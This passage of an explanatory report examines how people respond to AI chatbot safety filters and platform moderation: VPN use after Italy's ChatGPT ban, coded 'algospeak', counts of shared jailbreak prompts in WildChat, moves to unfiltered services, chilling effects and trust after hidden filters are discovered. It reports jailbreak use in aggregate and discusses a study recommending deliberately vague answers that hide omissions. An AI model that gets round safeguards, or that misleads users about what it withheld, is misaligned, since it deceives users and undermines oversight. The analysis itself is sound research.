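The evidence of circumvention is the same in both versions. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's relative scale, which doesn't measure their share of all searches, than the economists would have expected from other EU countries. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by roughly 10%, while ordinary use of the network barely changed. Neither figure measures how many people got back into ChatGPT, and the economists had no daily data on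 VPN use.

In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the fall in output and the quick recovery to the time developers needed to find a way round the ban. The larger study found no overall fall, so there was little recovery for circumvention to explain. Still, some Italians looked for a way round within days, when they knew about the ban, could find guides online and needed only a VPN. Some developers may not have bothered, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, was still available.

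### Changing the words

Social media users who can't switch off a filter often change their wording instead. In 2012 Instagram restricted tags that people used to promote eating disorders. It removed some tags from search results but still let users post them. Other tags carried warnings and links to help.

Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied the results in *Thyghgapp* (2016), using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. People largely replaced the banned tags with misspellings. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), people created an average of 40 variants for each of the 17 restricted terms, nearly 700 in all. The variants also grew more complex over time. Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals, and more often discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

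The data don't fully support the claim in the university's headline that the bans made things worse. The people who learned new spellings may have been the most committed members of the community from the start. If the casual members dropped out, the average post would look more extreme and attract more support without anyone having changed. The study does show that the bans failed to break up the community, and that its remaining posts were harder for Instagram, and for anyone offering help, to find by searching for known words.

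Unusual spellings can do more than get round a filter. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, found that these spellings became more frequent over time in the same kind of community. They note that distinctive language helps a group build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Some people may therefore use a misspelling because their friends do, whether or not it still gets past a filter.

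Many people who use coded language have nothing harmful to hide. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used such language, known on TikTok as "algospeak", writing "lebean" for "lesbian", for example. The creators tried to predict how TikTok's software would analyse a video, and chose words that would get past it but still let the intended viewers find the video. They complained that moderation ignored context, seemed random and was biased against marginalised communities. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, a linguistic study, also links algospeak to moderation that falls more heavily on marginalised users. In interviews with 21 creators and viewers, queer users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, also described working out its moderation rules and adapting to them.

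Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, report that algospeak helped creators avoid penalties but often got in the way of making good videos. A health educator who has to disguise the names of body parts is harder to understand, especially for newcomers, who need the information most. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off between being understood and avoiding detection, and proposes a way to measure the point at which a disguised message stops making sense.

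The codes also stop working over time. "The platform learns," Daniel Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, so users have to keep inventing new ones. Creators can't easily tell which codes they need, because a creator who always disguises a word can't find out whether the video would have done just as well without the disguise.

Coded language depends on an audience that learns the code, and a private chat with an AI model has no such audience. A chatbot user who wants to get round a filter has to work alone or copy a method from strangers.

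### How often chatbot users try

Published conversation logs give a rough idea of how many people copy such prompts. The best-known collection is *WildChat* (2024), by Zhao, Ren and colleagues. They offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations, and gathered about a million. They then searched for seven ready-made prompts that people share online to make a chatbot ignore its rules. The prompts appeared roughly 10,000 times, or about once in every hundred conversations. Well under 1% of users sent them, and most of these prompts were meant to produce sexual writing.

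This is a poor guide to ordinary chatbot use. The service was free and required no account, which probably attracted people who wanted to write things they would rather not have linked to their names. It also attracted developers and researchers testing the models. These users may have inflated the count, but searching for seven known prompts also misses people who made up their own or simply rephrased a refused request. The logs don't show intent either, since a novelist whose love scene was refused might paste in the same prompt as someone planning a crime.

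The collection also dates from 2023 and 2024, before several of the filters described earlier existed. The companies could produce better figures from their own records, but a hidden filter would make users' intent even harder to judge, because someone who rewords a question after a weak answer may not know there is a filter to evade.

### Leaving for a site without the filter

When some providers follow a rule and others ignore it, it is easier to measure how many users leave. Since 2023 many American states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest, began checking ages in Louisiana and withdrew from many other states, while some competitors carried on as before.

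*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in states that passed these laws with searches in a weighted mix of other states with similar earlier trends. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub had fallen by 51%, while searches for its main rival that did not check ages had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by about 24%.

The two changes are percentages of different totals, so they may not cancel out. If there had been 100 searches for Pornhub and 60 for its rival, the new numbers would be 49 and 89, and the total would have fallen from 160 to 138, or about 14%. If both sites had started at 100, the total would have fallen by only 1.5%. Lang and colleagues think an overall fall is likely. Searches also differ from visits, because regular visitors to a site may never search for it.

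Leaving was easier for these users than getting round the filter, because a rival site offers much the same thing for free, while a VPN takes some effort and may cost money. But those who left went to sites that ignore a child-protection law and may be no stricter about the material they host.

Communities find it harder to move than individuals do, because their members have to end up in the same place. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two hateful forums that Reddit banned in 2015. Many members stopped using Reddit altogether. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80% and did not simply carry the abuse into other forums.

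That study could not follow the people who left, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did so for two other Reddit forums in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021). One was r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was r/Incels, for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both groups set up their own websites, which had fewer active users, posts and newcomers than the Reddit forums had had. However, the language on the site that replaced r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation, while there was no comparable change among the former members of r/Incels.

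Some of the shift at r/The_Donald's successor could have come from moderate members dropping out, as with the eating-disorder tags. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that people whose usernames they could match across the two sites also changed after the move, so departures probably don't explain all of the shift. The remaining members were also on a site without Reddit's rules, during a bitter period in American politics.

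### Threats to cancel and actual departures

When an AI company changes a product, users' public complaints are much easier to count than the accounts they close. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 distinction between exit, which is leaving a service that has got worse, and voice, which is complaining in the hope of changing it. The two can work against each other, because someone with a good alternative can leave quietly. The people who protest most may therefore be those who find it hardest to leave.

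Replika's users had particular reasons to protest when its maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay without warning in early February 2023. The app offers an AI companion that people talk to over months or years, and some had paid for romantic and sexual roleplay. After the change, companions deflected advances they had previously accepted. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. Researchers led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed posts from this period and found that users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the old one.

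In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1. Users won this by protesting, since no rewording would reliably bring back a character's personality. Some had meanwhile moved to competing apps, though there is no good public count of how many. Moving was also risky, because the new app could close. One competitor, Soulmate, shut down that September, and Wu cites a study in which some of its users described the loss as a kind of death.

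The campaign to keep GPT-4o is better documented, but the evidence is also mainly of protest. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 that August, then brought it back after users objected. It introduced the safety router in September and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The posts show that people cared about changes in the model's behaviour and how OpenAI managed them, as well as access to the model. But one person can write many posts, and collecting by hashtag leaves out contented users and those who had already left.

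Even sincere threats to cancel are weak evidence of a filter's effect on total cancellations. Suppose a service has 10 million subscribers, and 5% of them cancel in an ordinary month. If an unpopular filter drives out another 10,000, cancellations rise from 500,000 to 510,000. Ten thousand angry posts would fill a forum for weeks, but a 2% rise in cancellations could easily be lost in the normal monthly variation. Posts can also understate the effect, because most people who cancel a subscription don't announce it. Measuring the effect properly would require cancellation dates for users the filter affected and for similar users it didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic could make that comparison, but neither has published one for the filters described here.

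There is therefore little evidence that users move to other companies. The founder who spoke to Axios said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, but they could do that without leaving it. People who use several models can switch one type of request to a competitor without cancelling, so counts of cancellations would not include them.

Some users go further and run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own computer. No company can then change the model, route a message elsewhere or add an instruction without their knowledge. The model may still refuse requests because of its training, as downloaded Chinese models do on some political subjects. The largest models need expensive hardware, and the ones that fit on a laptop are much weaker.

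Downloads of open-weight models are a poor measure of how many people leave because of filters. A single developer's automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, and people also choose these models to save money, protect confidential documents or work offline. A local model also doesn't replace the particular model a user has lost. OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, for example. When Wu was writing, programmers could still use a version from November 2024 through the API, but not the later version that ChatGPT's users had grown attached to.

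### Who leaves, and who becomes less safe

The people most able to get round a filter differ from other users. Before the Instagram block, people in China who posted to Twitter tended to live in cities, know English and talk about technology. Running a model locally takes similar skills. Filters therefore most affect people with less knowledge or motivation, such as the student who asks one question about venom and accepts a thin answer. Someone determined to do harm has a high *B*, so they will put up with a high *C*.

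Filters can still reduce harm. Nearly half of the Instagram users stopped posting, and the communities forced off Reddit shrank. A filter that discourages the casual majority may prevent a good deal of impulsive harm. It also reduces the number of newcomers, which matters when a community recruits. But those who continue are likely to be riskier on average, so a provider should not assume that halving the number of users halves the harm.

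When users leave, the company can also misjudge its filter. Suppose 1,000 users regularly trigger the filter, and 300 of them move to a service without one. If all 1,000 had triggered it about equally often, the company would see flagged requests fall by about 30%, just as if those 300 people had stopped making those requests. If the 300 are harmless users who were tired of false positives, the remaining flags will look more accurate, even though the filter's rule has not improved.

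The effect of leaving depends on why the filter was there. A toxicologist who gets a full answer from a competitor is better off, and nobody else is worse off. Someone in a mental health crisis who leaves ChatGPT because its tone keeps changing may end up using a companion app with fewer protections, or a local model where no one could notice the crisis.

The danger to other people depends on what the alternative can do. If someone seeking help with a weapon leaves for a much weaker model, the filter still helps by keeping the stronger model out of their hands. That benefit shrinks as downloadable models improve. The company that turned the person away also can no longer see what they ask.

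## What do users stop asking?

Some people stop asking certain lawful questions instead of getting round a filter or leaving the service. This is called the chilling effect, a term from American law. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that the US Supreme Court invoked it after the Second World War when it struck down overreaching anti-Communist laws. Such laws could also silence people who had every right to speak.

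### Fear of punishment, or fitting in

The usual explanation, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out in 1978, is fear of punishment. People who aren't sure whether something is allowed often decide that it isn't worth the risk. The pharmacology student might know that a question about venom is harmless and still not ask it, for fear of having their account suspended. Later scholars added fears about privacy, such as the worry that someone will use personal information in an unexpected way.

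In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) argues that fear of punishment explains too little about chilling effects. In his view, people who are unsure how to behave follow what others do or approve of, often without consciously deciding to. A chilling effect can therefore change what people say as well as how much they say. For instance, someone might still post about an election but give the opinion they think most people hold.

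Penney draws on an experiment from the 1930s. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a still point of light in a dark room, where it appears to move, and asked how far it had moved. People's answers varied when they were alone. In groups of three, answering aloud, they tended to agree on a distance, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. This suggests that people may follow a norm even when they are alone, as they would be in a chat with an AI model, though guessing a distance is very different from deciding whether to ask about abortion.

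The remedy depends on why people stop asking. If they fear punishment, a credible promise that nobody will be punished for asking should get them asking again. If they are trying to fit in, it might help more to show them that other people ask the same things.

On either account, a vague rule could silence more people than a clear one. People who can't tell where the limit is may stay well short of it, and they rely more on what seems normal. Uncertainty about surveillance works the same way. In the panopticon, a prison design by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching, so they had to behave as if one always was. Because OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds for hacking requests, a security researcher might avoid the whole subject, when a published limit would have ruled out only a few requests. However, Penney also cites research by Yuval Feldman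 and Doron Teichman suggesting that a law can be too unclear to guide people well.

A filter that nobody suspects may make some answers worse, but it should have no chilling effect, because people who don't know about it have no reason to change their questions. Once someone discovers it, the chilling effect can spread well beyond the requests the filter acts on, as with the safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5.

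### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

The best-known measurements come from a discovery of this kind, though of surveillance rather than a filter. In June 2013 newspapers began reporting on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service. The documents described how the agency collected people's internet communications. The surveillance was already under way, so a sudden change in behaviour that June would be a response to the news.

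In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for such a change on Wikipedia. The US Department of Homeland Security had a list of keywords for monitoring social media, and Penney chose the 48 English-language articles that matched its terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". He collected their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totalled more than 81 million.

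His method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In its simplest form:

views = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *t*₀)*D*

Here *t* counts the months, *t*₀ is the month of the event, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The sudden jump or drop is *c*, and the change in the monthly trend is *d*. In an invented example where views grow by 40,000 a month, then drop by 500,000 at once and keep falling by 20,000 a month, *c* is −500,000 and *d* is −60,000.

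Penney found a sudden drop and a change in the trend, which suggests the effect lasted. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where he was a fellow, puts the drop at nearly 30%. The drop was larger for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already looked at Google searches around the same date, tracking 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how sensitive each term was, since some might get a user into trouble with the government and others might be embarrassing if a friend found out. The effect was much smaller than on Wikipedia. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the effect small but definite, and called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a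 wild exaggeration".

Accounts of the Google study differ on where searches fell. StatsChat mentions a change only in the United States. Priceonomics, which charted the researchers' data, reports that searches likely to cause trouble with the government fell among users generally, while embarrassing searches fell only among people outside the United States. A later version of the study, which Penney quotes, covered 41 countries and again found a fall. The drop in embarrassing searches is puzzling, because the NSA doesn't reveal people's searches to their friends. People might behave more conventionally whenever they feel watched, but then embarrassing searches should probably have fallen among Americans too.

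Penney told Hendrix that he and the legal scholar Danielle Citron have since found a similar effect in Google and Wikipedia data after the 2022 Dobbs decision, in which the US Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion. A second case makes coincidence less likely. But Dobbs changed the law as well as people's fears about privacy, so this case can't show how much surveillance alone contributed.

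### Could something else explain the fall?

One objection is that Penney's list contains words that interest a government department, which may not be the words that worry readers. He partly addressed this by asking 415 people online to rate the topics for privacy concerns. He also used almost every term in the terrorism category, leaving out only a few that had no matching article or too many, so he had little room to pick articles that suited his hypothesis.

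A bigger problem is that interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 probably sent many people to these articles two months before the disclosures, so views might have dropped by June anyway. Many students also stop writing essays in June, and Penney had only one earlier June for comparison. He examined the effect of war news separately and checked his results against comparison groups. These groups help if the same holidays and news stories affected them too, but none is likely to match articles about terrorism perfectly.

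The period was also fairly short, with 17 months before the disclosures and 15 from June 2013 onwards. Some scholars had expected any online chilling effect to fade as people got used to surveillance. The change in trend suggests that this effect did not fade within 15 months, but it isn't evidence about readers today.

People may also have gone elsewhere. In Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker acknowledges that the data can't show whether users outside the United States switched to search engines based in other countries. Some of the fall on Google could therefore come from people leaving Google. Wikipedia still counts readers who hide their location, so ordinary privacy tools would not explain the fall there, but readers could have found the same facts on another site.

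Traffic figures show what people did, but not why. People can give their reasons in surveys, but they may exaggerate or be wrong about what they would have done. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove describes a dilemma for the courts. If they simply believe people who say they were deterred from speaking, anyone can make the claim, but it is often impossible to prove what someone would otherwise have said.

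An experiment can get closer to the cause. In one based on Facebook, published in 2016 and summarised by Penney, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed participants terms of agreement reminding them that their online activity could be monitored. People who thought their political opinions were outside the mainstream were then less willing to express them. This supports both accounts, since people with unusual opinions have more reason to fear the government and to feel out of step.

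### A model of speaking out and holding back

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models fear of punishment mathematically. The model has a population and an authority, which could be a government or a social media platform. Each person would like to express a level of dissent *δ*, between 0 and 1, and chooses to express a level *a*, between 0 and *δ*.

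The authority chooses its level of surveillance *ν*, the severity of its punishment *ψ* and its tolerance *τ*, which is the most dissent it will leave unpunished. It notices dissent of strength *a* with probability *ν* + (1 − *ν*)*a*, so stronger dissent is easier to spot. Its total loss is the dissent people express, weighted by how much it objects to dissent, plus what it loses by carrying out punishments.

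A person's payoff is

*β*(1 − *δ* + *a*) − punishment

where *β* is boldness, meaning how much the person cares about acting as they wish. People lose some of this payoff when they hold back and some when the authority punishes them.

If every offence brings the same punishment, people respond in one of three ways. Those whose desired dissent is within the tolerance comply and lose nothing. The rest either self-censor, cutting what they say to exactly *τ*, or defy the authority and say everything they want to. Defiance pays only if *β* is greater than (1 − *ν*)*ψ* and the person's desired dissent is above

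(*βτ* + *νψ*) ÷ (*β* − (1 − *ν*)*ψ*)

Take *β* = 2, *τ* = 0.2 and *ψ* = 1. With surveillance at 0.2, the threshold for defiance is (0.4 + 0.2) ÷ (2 − 0.8) = 0.5. If surveillance rises to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.625. The table gives the expected payoffs for four people.

| Desired dissent | Speak fully, surveillance 0.2 | Speak fully, surveillance 0.6 | Hold back to 0.2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
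| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | not needed | Comply |
| 0.4 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.60 | Self-censor |
| 0.6 | 1.32 | 1.16 | 1.20 | Defy at 0.2, self-censor at 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.80 | Defy |

The extra surveillance silences only the third person, although neither the rule nor the penalty has changed. Daymude and colleagues see the fall in Wikipedia traffic as an example of this.

The same formulas apply if people have to guess the authority's policy, but their behaviour then depends on what they believe the policy is. Suppose surveillance is 0.2 and people think the tolerance is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. Someone whose desired dissent is 0.2 will cut it to 0.1, although the real rule allowed all of it. But the threshold for defiance also drops, from 0.5 to about 0.33, because obeying now means giving up more. A rule that looks stricter than it is could therefore make the mildest dissenters hold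 back while provoking some of the others to defy it.

The pattern changes if the punishment grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect. People who want to go slightly over the limit may do so because they risk little, while those with stronger views tone them down but still speak. This is closer to a service that starts with warnings and bans people only for serious or repeated breaches.

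In the model, the authority can always silence everyone by tolerating nothing, noticing everything and threatening a penalty so severe that it never has to impose it. Daymude and colleagues also simulated authorities that each had a population of 100,000 and adjusted their policies in small steps. Many ended up close to total suppression, but when people were bold enough, the authority almost always ended up tolerating nearly all dissent.

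An AI company has different interests from this authority. It wants customers to ask harmless questions because they pay to do so. Those customers can also leave, which nobody in the model can do. The model also treats surveillance as free and leaves out social pressure. It is more useful for showing how users might react to what they believe about a filter than for predicting what a company will do.

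### Who might be reading?

Some chatbot users hold back because people they know may see their questions. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), Song, Lee and colleagues surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared accounts for ChatGPT and similar services, then interviewed 36 people about sharing. Members of a shared account can usually open each other's chats, and 30 of the 36 admitted doing so.

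Many users changed their behaviour because they knew this. Some avoided sensitive subjects or wrote more politely than they would have alone. One wanted to ask for a fortune reading based on their date of birth, but didn't like to reveal anything personal: "I think about asking, then stop myself." Others asked and then deleted the chat, or moved private questions to their own free accounts.

A few users wrote with other readers in mind, including one who polished the English in requests for conversation practice. This fits Penney's view that being observed changes what people say as well as silencing them. Their co-users could punish them only by thinking less of them. However, the study doesn't show how many questions went unasked, and the people who switched to a private account had not given up their questions.

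The stakes are higher when the police might read the chat. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Fifteen of the 18 felt comfortable or neutral about asking chatbots these questions in general, but many felt differently about asking about abortion.

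| Would they ask a chatbot about abortion? | States that ban abortion | States where it is legal |
|---|---|---|
| Had done so or would | 2 | 5 |
| Would not | 6 | 4 |

In states with a ban, people who would not ask mainly cited legal risk. In the other states, some also feared legal consequences, while others preferred a more reliable source, which is not a chilling effect.

People can hold back because of a filter that may not exist. Several participants thought the authorities could subpoena their chats. Others imagined something like a hidden filter that would combine sensitive words with a user's location and report them. One participant in Texas thought certain prompts might act as "red flags". Another said they had not yet seen the government demand chats from an AI company.

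A participant in Tennessee said, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't". More often, people asked but left out personal details. Fifteen of the 18 participants had withheld something, such as their name, location or health details. One pointed out that she got general answers because she gave general information. A vague answer may therefore result from the user's own caution, even if the user blames a filter.

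This is a small study, and many answers describe what people would do, not what they did. It included only people who already used chatbots for these subjects, so it missed anyone too worried to start.

### Expecting a refusal

A user may also stay silent because they expect the chatbot to refuse. Some participants in states where abortion is legal believed chatbots would avoid questions about abortion even there. One wondered whether ChatGPT was allowed to give the same information in every state. These participants were thinking about whether the chatbot would answer, not about who might read the question.

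If a filter only blocks a request, the user has wasted a message, whereas someone who thinks the police are reading may fear arrest. In the example above, with surveillance at 0.2, cutting the severity from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold for defiance from 0.5 to about 0.22, and almost everyone who wanted to ask would do so. A block could still put people off if they thought it would count against their account, or if they had been refused several times and decided that asking was pointless.

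The two fears also call for different responses. Someone who expects a refusal needs to know what the chatbot will answer, while someone worried that others will read the chat needs to know who can see it and how long the company keeps it. A notice that a filter blocked a request could ease the first fear but worsen the second, because it reveals that something checked the message. In the experiment with blocked articles in China, people who saw a notice became more likely to read about the topic, but they were not confiding anything personal.

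*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) comes closest to testing what such a warning does in a chatbot. The researchers had ten computer science students carry out everyday tasks, such as drafting emails, in a simulated version of ChatGPT. They did not tell the students beforehand that the study was about privacy. In a second session a few days later, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details, such as names or addresses. The panel highlighted the details and offered to remove or disguise them.

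Without the panel, the students focused on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. With it, they became more aware of sensitive information and did more to protect it, sometimes by editing messages themselves. But every student used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain some of the change. The researchers also set the tasks, so the students could hide details but had little chance to drop a question. And the panel offered help, whereas a safety filter may refuse a request or count it against the user.

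None of these studies measures the chilling effect of a safety filter. There seems to be no published experiment comparing how many harmless questions chatbot users ask after being told about a safety classifier with how many others ask without being told. Such an experiment would have to be large. If 2% of users normally asked about toxicology in a given week, and learning about the filter cut this to 1.8%, it would take about 73,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, by the formula used earlier to compare success rates. Few university researchers could recruit that many, but OpenAI could do it with a small share of ChatGPT's users. Even then, the company could not tell whether users who stopped asking ChatGPT had asked elsewhere or not at all.

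## What does discovering a hidden filter do to trust?

A user who discovers a hidden filter may object to the restriction, to its mistakes or to its concealment. Suppose the pharmacology student learns that a chatbot has been shortening its answers about snake venom. They might think a chatbot shouldn't withhold textbook science from anyone. They might accept the rule but complain that it was wrongly applied to homework. Or they might accept both the rule and the odd mistake, but still be annoyed that they unknowingly based an essay on a weakened answer.

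A company can respond to these complaints separately, by narrowing the rule, improving the classifier or adding a notice. When Anthropic made the Fable 5 safeguard visible, it addressed only the concealment, and some critics still wanted the restriction removed.

Volunteer moderators run each Reddit community, and most communities don't tell people when their posts are removed. A removed post stays on its author's profile page, so the author can easily miss the removal. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed Reddit users a few hours after a removal and analysed 907 replies. About 42% of these people had not known about the removal until the researchers contacted them.

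Most respondents also described their reaction in their own words. About 37% did not understand why the moderators had removed the post, 28.5% thought the moderation was unjust, and 16% complained about the moderators' communication, usually because there had been none. Many people had more than one complaint, but some objected only to not being told. One didn't object to the removal but wrote that "it's not ok that I didn't get informed". Only 8% of the people contacted replied, and they may have been angrier than those who didn't.

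### What an experiment would have to vary

Concealment can't upset people until they find out about it. To measure its effect, an experiment would have to give several groups the same filtered answers and vary only what the researchers tell each group and when. The trust ratings in this table are invented to show how the comparison would work.

| Group | What participants get | Trust at the end, out of 7 |
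|---|---|---|
| No filter | Full answers | 5.5 |
| Told at once | Filtered answers, each with a notice | 4.8 |
| Told later | The same filtered answers, with the filter revealed at the end | 4.0 |
| Never told | The same filtered answers | 5.3 |

In this example, open filtering lowers trust by 0.7 points, and concealment lowers it by another 0.8 once people discover it. To measure the effect of mistakes, the researchers would run the experiment once with harmless requests and again with requests that most people think a chatbot should refuse. They would also need to remind the "told at once" group about the filter at the end, so that both groups have it fresh in mind.

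Given the same numbers, a company might be tempted to hide a filter. If the chance of discovery is *p*, average trust with a hidden filter is 5.3 − 1.3*p*, which is higher than the 4.8 for open filtering as long as *p* is below about 38%.

No published experiment seems to have tested how discovering a hidden AI safety filter affects trust. The nearest study is Park and De Freitas (2026), *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, which looked at brands that use AI to hide abusive comments under their adverts. As with a shadowban, the commenter can still see the hidden comment. In online experiments, hiding such comments made people more willing to buy. This benefit remained when the brand announced its own moderation policy. When the social media platform revealed the practice instead, the result depended on what the brand had hidden. Park and De Freitas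 had predicted a backlash if the comments attacked the brand, because hiding them would look self-interested, but not if they contained hate speech.

If the same is true of AI companies, a hidden filter should damage trust more when someone else exposes it and when it serves the company's interests. That would help to explain the anger over Fable 5, whose safeguard also protected Anthropic from competitors. But the two kinds of disclosure in the experiments differed in content as well as source, since a brand's policy statement doesn't show people the hidden comments. The participants were also onlookers whose own writing hadn't been filtered.

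### What explanations do on Reddit

There is more evidence on explanations, although most of it is about behaviour, not trust. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals reduced the odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for AI services that could never explain every decision by hand.

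A later study of about 10,000 Reddit users, described by the UF Warrington College of Business, also found that users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially when they received an explanation. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) studied two large Reddit communities and found that people who saw explanations for other users' removals went on to post more, which suggests that seeing explanations doesn't discourage them from posting.

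None of these researchers assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain more often to people who seem sincere, and those people might have broken fewer rules anyway. Fewer removals are also ambiguous, because people who stop posting anything risky, including things the rules allow, will have fewer posts removed.

In the 2019 survey, people who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair. The link with fairness (a standardised coefficient of 0.384) was more than four times as strong as the link with willingness to post there again (0.088). An explanation may therefore improve people's opinion of a decision without making them much more likely to stay. People who thought the rules were clear also judged removals fairer, but people who had read the rules before posting judged removals less fair. Some of those who had read the rules complained that they had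 followed them and lost the post anyway. Publishing rules can create this problem for an AI company too, because users can check decisions against the rules and notice mistakes.

An explanation also has to be informative. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a thread on the forum of the software maker Discourse, participants discussed whether Discourse's messages to users about their flagged posts were good enough. The messages gave a category such as "inappropriate", and one participant objected that a user would just reply that the post was fine. Anthropic's API uses similarly broad labels, such as "bio", for its refusals. But Jhaver and colleagues cite an experiment by René Kizilcec in which too much information about how a system worked reduced people's trust in it.

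### The refusals people like best

The best evidence on chatbots compares styles of refusal. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight replies from a chatbot. The researchers gave participants a motive for each question, harmless for half of the questions and harmful for the other half. For example, someone asking how vaccines work might be a medical student, or might be writing a speech against vaccination.

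The replies came in five styles: full answers, blunt refusals, refusals with a reason, refusals that offered something related, and what the researchers call partial compliance. Partial compliance replies seemed cooperative but were deliberately vague, and didn't disclose that anything had been left out. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7 straight after reading it. The table gives the average ratings estimated with the researchers' statistical model.

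| Style of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Blunt refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

People value a reason for a refusal even when they get none of the answer. Adding a reason to a blunt refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points and transparency by about 1.5.

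People liked partial answers much better than any open refusal. They also rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, although a partial answer doesn't disclose that anything is missing. Participants partly noticed the omissions. They rated the chatbot's compliance with the request 1.34 points lower for partial answers than for full ones, compared with 4.18 points lower for blunt refusals. But the transparency ratings show that people can't reliably judge openness from the reply alone.

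Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers to keep users safe and satisfied. A service that followed this advice without telling users would be running a hidden filter. The experiment doesn't show that people prefer concealment, because the partial answers also gave more information than the refusals. The researchers could have separated the effect of concealment from the effect of extra information by adding a reply that gave the same general information but admitted leaving out the details. They could also have told participants what each partial answer left out, then asked them to rate it again.

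The participants were also role-playing. A real medical student might fail an exam because a chatbot was vague about vaccines, and would probably care more about discovering the filter afterwards than someone who was only pretending to be a student and had nothing to lose.

### What the Keep4o protesters objected to

The Keep4o campaigners had a personal stake in their protest. They mainly opposed the withdrawal of GPT-4o, but ChatGPT's safety router became one of their grievances. Two studies published in 2026 examined their posts on X.

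Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the campaign's posts by main subject. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 15.3% were mainly about how OpenAI had responded and whether people could trust it. Another 7.9% were mainly about routing and other interventions in model behaviour, such as safety mechanisms and changes to settings, so the share about routing alone must be smaller.

Wu also recorded what people demanded, whatever a post's main subject. In about 22% of the posts, people called on OpenAI to disclose or explain its decisions, or to take responsibility for them. In about 10%, they called for an end to interventions in the model's behaviour. The reasons for the two demands tended to differ. In posts against the interventions, 39% of users argued that there was no equal replacement for GPT-4o and 15% appealed to users' rights. In posts demanding accountability, the shares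 were 16% and 38%. So people distinguished to some extent between a worse product and poor treatment by the company. However, the demands for accountability also covered GPT-4o's retirement, so they don't measure anger about concealment.

The classification is provisional. The model could not assign 23% of the posts to any subject, a larger share than it assigned to any single subject. Wu has checked the reliability of the coding for people's reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, but not yet for subjects or demands.

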